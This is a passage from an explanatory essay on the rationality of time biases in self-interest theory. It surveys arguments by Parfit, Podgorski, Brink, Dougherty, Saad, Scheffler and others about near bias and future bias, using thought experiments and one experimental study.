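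Others can reject the second step, including some self-interest theorists. Suppose that a person's good consists in getting what he wants, and that he has reason to promote his good. Garfield wants his pains to fall on other days, so it is in one way better for him if they do, and he has a reason to prefer it. The usual restrictions on the desire theory don't exclude this preference. It concerns his own life, he is fully informed, he still has it when the pain comes, and he may be glad to have it. A preference that supplies its own justification is suspicious, since Garfield can't have formed it for that reason. But Podgorski suggests that he might begin with an arbitrary preference, notice that satisfying it is good for him, and then keep it for that reason.

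Podgorski knows of only one serious attempt to show that reason requires us to care about dates as such, and it wouldn't help Garfield. Bradley Saad starts from the view that past and present events exist but future ones don't yet. On this view, an event that happens earlier will have existed for longer, and Saad argues that this makes a good event better and a bad one worse. Podgorski objects that a pleasure gets better by going on for longer, not by continuing to exist as a past event after it is over.

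Podgorski argues that it adds nothing to call Garfield imprudent for choosing the more painful operation. If reason required people always to prefer what is best for themselves, Garfield would be irrational, but so would the composer who ruins her health for her opera. If reason requires only some concern for one's own good, Garfield may have that concern and still hate Mondays. To rule out his hatred of Mondays, we need a further argument that it is arbitrary, and if that argument works, we don't need to mention prudence. Calling the requirement "prudential rationality" doesn't help, Podgorski says, because we could also invent a "Monday-prudential rationality" that Garfield satisfies. We would have to show that only prudential rationality has authority over what he should do.

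Parfit thought such preferences so obviously irrational that we should reject any theory that permits them. Podgorski leaves open whether to reject such theories or to trust our intuitions about Garfield less. Ruth's defenders have to make the same choice. If they say that preferences need no reasons, they must also excuse Garfield and the Tuesday man. If they say that preferences do need reasons, they must show that we have a reason to care less about a pain because it is two years away, but not because it falls on a Tuesday.

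## Near bias and future bias, 1984 to the present

Ruth cares less about a pain because it is two years away. Parfit's purest example of this attitude is an imaginary man called Proximus, who cares more about the nearer part of his future simply because it is nearer. Proximus knows the facts, thinks clearly and has no wish to be different, and he often postpones a pain even though he knows this will make it much worse. Hume called his own weakness for the near a "natural infirmity" that he might regret, but egoists don't usually regret favouring themselves. Parfit therefore thinks that comparing bias towards the near with bias towards oneself is fair only if Proximus has no regrets either.

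A critic might tell Proximus that the first rule of rationality is to reject what one knows to be worse. Proximus accepts this rule when two pains differ only in how bad they are. But his pains also differ in date, and he chooses the worse one only when the extra delay matters more to him now than the extra pain. A self-interest theorist can't object that a later pain hurts just as much, since he lets people care less about strangers' pains, which also hurt just as much. He might instead say that he needs no argument, because we simply see that it matters who feels a pain but not when they feel it. Parfit tests this claim with a story about a hospital.

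### Ten hours yesterday or one hour today

Parfit imagines waking up in hospital, where he has come for an operation that is safe and always works. The surgeon needs his cooperation and so can't use an anaesthetic, but patients afterwards take a drug that makes them forget the last few hours. A nurse can't remember which of two patients he is. Either he had the longest such operation on record yesterday and suffered for ten hours, or he will have a short one later today and suffer for one hour. While she checks, he hopes he is the first patient, although his life would then contain nine more hours of pain.

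The drug makes the comparison fair, because memories of pain can themselves be painful and future pain has no counterpart to them. With the drug, Parfit has only a belief about the pain and an ability to imagine it, whether the pain is past or future. He also gives a version without amnesia, in which he remembers suffering yesterday but not for how long. Either he suffered for five hours and it is over, or he suffered for two and has another hour to come. He would again prefer the longer ordeal, and he expects most of us to agree.

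This preference is future bias, and it can make near bias hard to see. Suppose Parfit discounts a pain by half if it is a year away, and a treatment will be half as painful if he waits a year. The later pain then counts for a quarter as much as the immediate one, but he may still have the treatment now to avoid a year of dread. At his tenth birthday party, he decided always to eat the marzipan last so that the best part would still be ahead of him.

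Sidgwick thought that equal concern for all parts of one's life was a prominent part of the common idea of rationality. In *Temporal Neutrality and the Bias Toward the Future*, Scheffler (2021) replies that Sidgwick was almost certainly mistaken, since most of us have strong preferences that conflict with such equal concern. Parfit's case presents the self-interest theorist with a dilemma. If it is rational to prefer the ten hours of pain yesterday, timing can matter, and he has to explain why nearness can't. If it is irrational, he has to call nearly everybody irrational for being relieved that a pain is over.

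A neutralist might reply that our feelings may change with time while our preferences stay neutral, as Philosophy, et cetera (2007) suggests. Nobody later regrets having felt excited as a show was about to start, but people do regret choosing a small pleasure sooner over a greater one later. The blog's *Preferring Pains to be Past* (2007) adds that if nobody can act on a preference for a pain to be past, it is hard to see what that preference amounts to beyond relief. But we do have preferences about things we can't affect. In *Future-Bias and Practical Reason*, Dougherty (2015) points out that he prefers that the First World War had not happened. If Parfit could make it true that his operation was yesterday, he would, so his attitude seems to be more than a feeling.

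### Whether it matters that we cannot change the past

The most natural defence of future bias is that worrying about the past is useless. Parfit replies with the case of a prisoner who knows that he will be tortured later today and can do nothing about it. The prisoner still dreads the torture, and he will be greatly relieved when it is over. So we care about future pains even when, like past pains, they are beyond our control.

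The self-interest theorist can answer that attitudes follow general rules. We can affect many future pains and no past ones, so someone who minded both equally would waste attention he could use to avoid pain. Parfit replies that a similar argument supports Proximus's bias towards the near. We have less time to prevent nearer pains, so it is useful to attend to them first. If the general usefulness of an attitude justifies it even where it is useless, then the bias towards the near is justified as well as the bias towards the future.

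One objection is that near bias often makes people act against their own interests, as Ruth does, whereas nobody can move a pain into the past at the cost of making it worse. Parfit gives three replies. An attitude can be bad for us without being irrational, as grief often is. The objection also assumes that Proximus should be guided by what is bad for him over his whole life, which he denies. Finally, Parfit thinks that future bias is bad for us too.

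The first answer seems right, but Parfit has not removed the practical difference between the two cases. Ruth's bias will lead her to suffer several days of severe pain that she could prevent, while the patient's hope does him no harm. A self-interest theorist could reasonably care more about correcting Ruth even if he had to call both of them irrational.

### Timeless

Parfit argues that future bias is bad for us by describing Timeless, a man who lacks it. Timeless is as distressed when he is reminded that he once had a month of agony as when he learns that he will have one, and he enjoys looking back on past pleasures as much as looking forward to future ones. Parfit himself can remember three days of severe pain he had in 1979 without any distress.

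Timeless is never relieved when something bad ends, but he is also never sad when something good ends. Parfit thinks Timeless gains more than he loses, because he can choose what to look back on. We have to think about bad things that may happen to have a chance of preventing them, but we can safely forget most of the bad things that have already happened and go over the good ones.

Timeless gains most as he grows old, when he has less to look forward to but more to look back on. Parfit asks us to imagine people who began to exist yesterday as adults, like Adam. If they were like Timeless, they would hardly be troubled that they had not existed the day before, since they would have their whole lives ahead of them. On his last day, Timeless can be just as untroubled that he will not exist tomorrow, since he has his whole life behind him. Parfit concedes that this reasoning suits people who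 live for making plans less well than people who take pleasures as they come.

Most of us would still think that Timeless is making a mistake. Suppose a nurse tells him the good news that his ten hours of agony were yesterday and not later today. He is just as gloomy as before, and asks why he should be pleased, since the ordeal was just as long and as much a part of his life. We want to tell him that it is over, but that only repeats that it is past.

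### The passage of time

Perhaps Timeless has overlooked that time passes. A future pain will come closer until he is suffering it, whereas a past pain only gets further away. Parfit shows how a self-interest theorist might use this idea, though he doesn't decide whether time really passes in this sense. Pains matter because of what they are like when they are present. A distant future pain matters as much as a near one because it too will be present one day, but a past pain doesn't matter because it will never be present again. On this view both Proximus and Timeless are irrational and the rest of us are not.

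This is probably the common-sense combination, but Parfit thinks it has an unwelcome consequence. He imagines being an exile whose mother is dying in the country he left. He hears that she will suffer terribly for months before she dies, and that he can't help her or even send a message. A day later he learns that the suffering has already happened and that she is dead. He would hardly be relieved. But if past pains don't matter because time has passed, he ought to feel as he would if she had died painlessly.

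The self-interest theorist might reply that past pains matter, but less. Parfit answers that being past isn't a matter of degree, and that this reply makes it hard to explain why people may be completely indifferent to their own past pains. Alternatively, the theorist could allow any attitude to past suffering, from great distress to indifference. This position is consistent, but it is odd to allow any attitude to the past and only one to the future. Parfit concludes that the theorist must condemn either our relief that a pain is over or the exile's distress.

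Podgorski asks whether any theory of time would explain why the future deserves more concern. If time doesn't pass, past and future are like left and right, and future bias looks arbitrary. The theories on which it does pass don't help much either:

- If only the present exists, past and future pains are equally unreal.
- If past, present and future all exist and a "spotlight" moves along them, the present is special but the future is no more so than the past.
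- If reality grows as events are added to it, past pains are real and future ones are not, which would be a reason to care more about the past.
- If reality shrinks as events drop out of it, future pains are real and past ones are not. This would support future bias, but almost nobody believes it.

He adds a case about time travel. A patient can have a one-hour operation tomorrow, or travel to the Middle Ages and have a cruder one that takes two hours. It would be foolish to choose the second operation because it would be in the past. We seem to care about what we have yet to undergo, whatever its date. Podgorski therefore also considers a proposal by the philosopher Karhu, who notes that my experiences affect those of my future self but not those of my past self. This is a real difference, but it is hard to see why it should affect how much I care about each. Teachers influence their students'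 beliefs, but nobody thinks they should therefore care more about their students than about their own teachers.

### Brink's full neutrality

In *Prospects for Temporal Neutrality*, Brink accepts the consequence that Parfit expected most people to reject, and defends neutrality about the past as well as the future. He applies it to an argument by the Roman poet Lucretius, who observed that we aren't distressed by the endless time before we were born. Since the time after our death will be just like it, Lucretius argued, death shouldn't distress us either.

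Brink accepts the comparison but thinks it can equally well support the opposite conclusion. Death is bad because it deprives us of good things we would have had by living longer. Being born earlier and dying on the same date would also have given us more of them, so we have some reason to regret our late birth. Some philosophers object that nobody could have been born earlier than she was. Brink answers that the same egg and sperm could have met sooner, and that in any case a person might discover she is older than she thought. Parfit, who was born in 1942, wrote that he would far rather have been born around 1700 and had Hume and Sidgwick among his friends. Brink adds that something may deserve regret without deserving much of our attention.

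Dougherty lists several other criticisms Brink makes of future bias. It is unstable, since a patient who on Monday would choose a one-hour operation over a four-hour one will wish on Wednesday that he had already had the longer one. It seems to apply only to pleasures and pains, because Brink might prefer a small disgrace in the future to a greater one in the past. It also seems not to apply to other people's pains unless they are close by. Brink suspects that we may simply be trying to avoid the pain of anticipation, and that evolution may have given us the bias whether or not it is rational.

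Parfit suggested that a neutralist could use evolution to explain why nearly everyone has the bias. Its popularity would then no longer be good evidence that it is justified. But evolution presumably also gave us our dislike of pain, which few people want to dismiss, so the explanation helps only if we already have reason to doubt that the bias is justified.

### What the experiments have found

Some of Brink's criticisms depend on what people actually prefer. In *Exploring Arbitrariness Objections to Time Biases*, Latham, Miller and colleagues (2024) report that recent experiments found no difference between people's preferences about their own experiences and about other people's, and none between pleasures or pains and other kinds of event. These results weaken two of Brink's criticisms, and perhaps Parfit's use of the case of the exile. But Caspar Hare argues that our concern for others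 is biased towards the future when they are near us and not when they are far away. The mother in Parfit's case is in a distant country, so experiments about people in general may not settle what we should say about her.

Neutralists can draw on other results. According to Latham and colleagues, people are more future-biased about bad events than about good ones, and those with one of the two biases are moderately more likely to have the other. They also take earlier studies to show that most people would probably prefer a past operation to a future one even if the past one were much more painful.

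Their own first experiment shows how researchers study these preferences. They recruited 583 people in the United States online and kept the 241 who followed the instructions and answered every comprehension question correctly. Participants imagined having taken a pill that prevents a fatal disease. At some time in the following year, the pill causes three days of intense pain, pleasure, happiness or depression, depending on which of four versions the participant read. They imagined waking up unable to remember whether this had already happened. Participants then answered one set of questions about whether they would rather have the side effect tomorrow or in five months, and another about whether they would rather it were in the past or the future. They could also say they had no preference.

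Latham and colleagues wanted to see whether both biases vary with something that shouldn't matter, such as whether the experience is a sensation or a mood. If they do, a neutralist could argue that neither bias is a response to reasons. But someone might want three days of pain five months from now because she is busy this week, and the researchers themselves ask whether their questions measure a pure concern with time. Variation also wouldn't by itself show that a bias is irrational, since people may have good reason to care more about when bad things happen than about when good things do.

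Researchers have also studied what causes future bias. Parfit's self-interest theorist appealed to the passage of time, but *Belief in Robust Temporal Passage (Probably) Does Not Explain Future-Bias* reports an experiment suggesting that belief in such passage is not the explanation. People also tend to value a future event more than an equally distant past one, and several explanations treat future bias as a case of this tendency. *Is Future Bias just a Manifestation of the Temporal Value Asymmetry?* describes the recent objection that people show the two tendencies under different conditions.

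### Pills that add a minute of pain

Parfit assumed that nobody could act on a preference about the past. Dougherty (2011), in *On Whether to Prefer Pain to Pass*, found that someone who also dislikes risk could. Dougherty counts a person as averse to risk if he will always accept a slightly lower average outcome to bring the good and bad outcomes of a gamble closer together. For example, he might swap a ticket with equal chances of paying $0 or $20 for one with equal chances of paying $8.50 or $10.50, although the second pays 50 cents less on average.

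Suppose Ruth's brother Sam is averse to risk and doesn't mind past pain at all. On Monday he enters a hospital where he has an equal chance of getting either of two courses of surgery. The early course means four hours of pain on Tuesday and one on Thursday. The late course means three hours on Thursday. He will forget any operation soon after having it, but he always knows what day it is.

On Monday a doctor offers him a pill that will shorten Thursday's pain by 29 minutes if he is on the early course and lengthen it by 31 minutes if he is on the late one. On Wednesday she offers him a second pill, which will lengthen Thursday's pain by 30 minutes if he is on the early course and shorten it by 30 minutes if he is on the late one. Each pill works only if he takes it on the day she offers it.

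| Pain Sam has to consider | Early course | Late course | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday, without pills | 5 h | 3 h | 2 h |
| Monday, with the first pill | 4 h 31 min | 3 h 31 min | 1 h |
| Wednesday, after the first pill only | 31 min | 3 h 31 min | 3 h |
| Wednesday, with both pills | 1 h 1 min | 3 h 1 min | 2 h |

On Monday all the pain is ahead of him, so the early course is the worse one. The first pill halves the difference between the courses and raises the average by only a minute, so we can suppose he takes it. By Wednesday any pain on Tuesday is over, so he no longer minds it, and the late course is now the worse one. The second pill narrows the difference without changing the average, so he takes it too. Together, the pills have only added a minute to Thursday's pain, whichever course he is on.

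Sam can foresee all this, but that won't help him. On each day he prefers to take the pill offered that day, whatever he does about the other one. He would refuse both if he could do so in a single decision on Monday, but on Wednesday he will have a choice about only one pill.

Dougherty thinks we have to accept one of four conclusions: a rational person can be vulnerable to this kind of loss; aversion to risk is irrational; future bias is irrational; or risk aversion and future bias are each permissible alone but not together. He hesitantly concludes that future bias is irrational. *Can We Turn People Into Pain Pumps?* treats the combination as rationally impermissible, but that alone doesn't settle which of the two to give up. Dougherty worries that there is no independent reason to object to the combination. If aversion to risk is irrational, it may be irrational to buy fire insurance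 from a company that expects to make a profit.

The philosophers Preston Greene and Meghan Sullivan, who also oppose future bias, have argued that risk aversion about pain is irrational. They reason that twice as much pain is twice as bad, so nobody should prefer a certain hour of pain to an even chance of two hours or none. Podgorski replies that Sam may value each hour of pain correctly but dislike gambling.

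One can also deny that Sam's choices on different days have to fit together, as with the traders and Ruth's vouchers. Dougherty answers that Sam's case differs from ordinary changes of mind. Someone who was liberal at twenty and is conservative at fifty no longer endorses her earlier views, but Sam thinks on both days that people should care about pain only while it is ahead of them. Podgorski considers this the most promising form of the argument, because it might show that something is wrong with Sam at a single moment. But he doubts that anyone has explained what "endorse" means here. It can't mean believing the preference is rational, because a person could have good evidence for that belief even if it were false. It also can't mean wanting to have the preference, because on Monday Sam would much rather be neutral on Wednesday.

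### Shocks, gardens and a free dinner

Podgorski also describes a case from the philosopher Christian Tarsney that doesn't depend on risk. A demon has given Tim thousands of equally painful shocks over several days, and Tim has lost count. He may now give himself one last shock or leave without it. The demon has a time machine and will send back instructions based on Tim's choice, so that Tim will have had 10,000 shocks before today if he takes the last one and 10,005 if he refuses. A future-biased Tim refuses, and Tarsney finds that reasonable.

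Podgorski adds an offer on the first day, when the demon proposes to make the next three shocks painless if Tim accepts two more at the end. All five shocks are still to come, so Tim accepts. If he later refuses the last shock, he suffers 10,002 painful shocks before that choice and two after it. If he had turned down the first offer and taken the last shock, he would have suffered 10,000 before and one after, which is better from both points of view. The story requires either time travel or the controversial view that a person should choose an act for what it would be evidence of, even if the act wouldn't cause it.

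Dougherty later looked for ordinary examples. In one, Victoria counts five hours of past pain or pleasure as equal to one hour in the future. She has a free hour and can mow the lawn or lie in the sun. A tidy lawn is worth 15 units to her, an hour's mowing counts for minus 10 and an hour's sunbathing for 10. Beforehand she prefers the sun, by 10 units to 5. Afterwards the mowing would count for only minus 2 and the sunbathing for 2, so she wishes that she had mowed, by 13 units to 2, even though she has learned nothing new about either option.

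Victoria also volunteers to clear rubbish from a riverbank, and decides the night before that five unpleasant hours would be a fair contribution. Once the five hours are over, she counts them as only one and concludes that she has not yet done her share. That is plainly absurd, but future bias may not be the reason. Whether she has done her share depends on how much she has put up with, not on how much she minds it now. She can be glad that the five hours are over and still count all of them. The lawn is a harder case, since she is asking only which afternoon she would now prefer to have had. But it isn't obvious that her regret is irrational, and Dougherty admits that some readers don't share his intuitions.

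Greene and Sullivan tried to use regret against future bias more directly. In their example, Jack wins a free dinner at a fine restaurant for any night in the coming week. All the nights are equally convenient, and he chooses Monday. On Tuesday he wishes the dinner were still to come, and regrets his choice. He can avoid this regret only by taking the last night available, and Greene and Sullivan say he would have to wait even if the dinner would be worse by then.

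Podgorski thinks they are wrong about the worse dinner, because Jack would regret his choice immediately, while both dinners were still ahead of him. If the dinners are equally good, choosing the last night doesn't seem foolish. He also rejects the assumption that a person may always prefer an option she won't regret. Suppose one pill makes me love lemon sorbet but love chocolate ice cream even more, and another makes me hate both, though the ice cream slightly less. I can take the first pill and eat sorbet, or take the second and eat ice cream. I would avoid regret only by choosing the second option, even though I would hate what I was eating.

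### Defending the near

Few philosophers have defended near bias, but Dale Dorsey has tried to do so by comparing it to our special concern for family and friends. Most people think we may give extra weight to the interests of those close to us. Dorsey suggests we may also give extra weight to the stages of our lives closest to the present one.

Podgorski objects that the usual grounds for favouring friends and family don't justify favouring our nearer future selves. We owe our parents gratitude and share a history with our friends, but Ruth next week has done no more for Ruth now than Ruth in two years has. Dorsey also suggests that caring more about someone can itself be a reason to favour them. If "caring" means only giving their interests more weight, anyone could justify favouring people with green eyes just by favouring them. If it means something like love, it isn't clear that we love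 ourselves next week more than ourselves in two years.

Parfit's argument about weakening psychological connections is the other main defence, and the philosopher Jeff McMahan supports it with an imaginary cure. A woman of twenty will die within five years unless she has a treatment that would give her about sixty more good years but erase her memories and completely change her character. McMahan expects most people to doubt that she should have it. Podgorski doesn't share this reaction, and thinks those who do may be moved by her present projects, which the treatment would end. He offers a clearer test, in which a patient has to take a pill that will change his personality and block his memories for one day. The patient also needs a painful operation, which will last one hour if he has it before the pill and two hours if he has it while the pill is working. The patient should surely choose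 the single hour, though he might reasonably choose two if weak connections justified caring less about pain.

### Saad's case for the earlier

In *The Sooner the Better*, Saad (2023) uses his argument that earlier events exist for longer to defend a different bias, a preference for good events to happen earlier and bad ones later, whether they are past or future. He imagines choosing whether to eat a bowl of blueberries now or later in the day, when he would enjoy them just as much. His argument favours eating them now if reality grows and time will one day end.

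Saad doesn't ask us to be confident of this. Anyone who thinks it at all likely that reality grows, and that existing for longer is more likely to make a good thing better than worse, should expect slightly more value from the earlier breakfast. The possibility that reality shrinks adds expected value to the later breakfast in the same way, but Saad thinks this is less plausible and so doesn't cancel the earlier breakfast's advantage.

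Podgorski's objection that a pleasure is no better for remaining part of the past still seems right, though Saad could reply that he needs only a small chance that it is wrong. But Saad's conclusion would hardly help anyone in this debate. It applies only when other things are equal, and he says that his argument comes nowhere near justifying a discount rate. So Proximus may postpone a pain that will stay the same, but the argument doesn't justify postponing one that delay would make worse. And since bad events should come later if possible on Saad's view, a patient choosing between equal past and future pains should prefer the future one, which is the reverse of future bias.

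### Scheffler and leading a life

Podgorski finds no good argument that any of these biases is required, and thinks the case against all of them depends on whether preferences need reasons. If they do, he sees little more reason for near bias or future bias than for Garfield's hatred of Mondays. He suggests that a bias towards the present deserves more attention. Parfit, too, thought neutrality least plausible when it implied that people should not mind their agony more while they were in it. A neutralist can reply that people may mind present agony more, but shouldn't end it if that means greater agony later.

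In a passage quoted in Esoteric Revue (2025), Samuel Scheffler writes that we shouldn't aim to show that future bias is rationally required or even rationally defensible. He is reluctant to criticise it because it is "woven into the fabric of human life", and removing it would damage much that we care about. The London Review of Books' review of his book *One Life to Lead* describes a broader theme, that nobody can lead a life while remaining neutral between all the points in it.

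Some of his examples have nothing to do with pleasure or pain. Marginal Revolution's *One Life to Lead, and Scheffler’s stance on time neutrality* (2025) mentions an author who will write six good books in her life and cares how many of them are still to come. Her concern is natural, but a neutralist might explain it by her interest in having work to do. She can have that interest without thinking that a future book is worth more than a past one.

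Scheffler's defence is more persuasive about relief than about Ruth's near bias. Timeless, who is as gloomy after an operation as before it, would be hard to recognise as one of us. But someone who stopped putting off her fillings would seem much the same person as before, so even if near bias is also part of human life, we could probably lose it without much damage.
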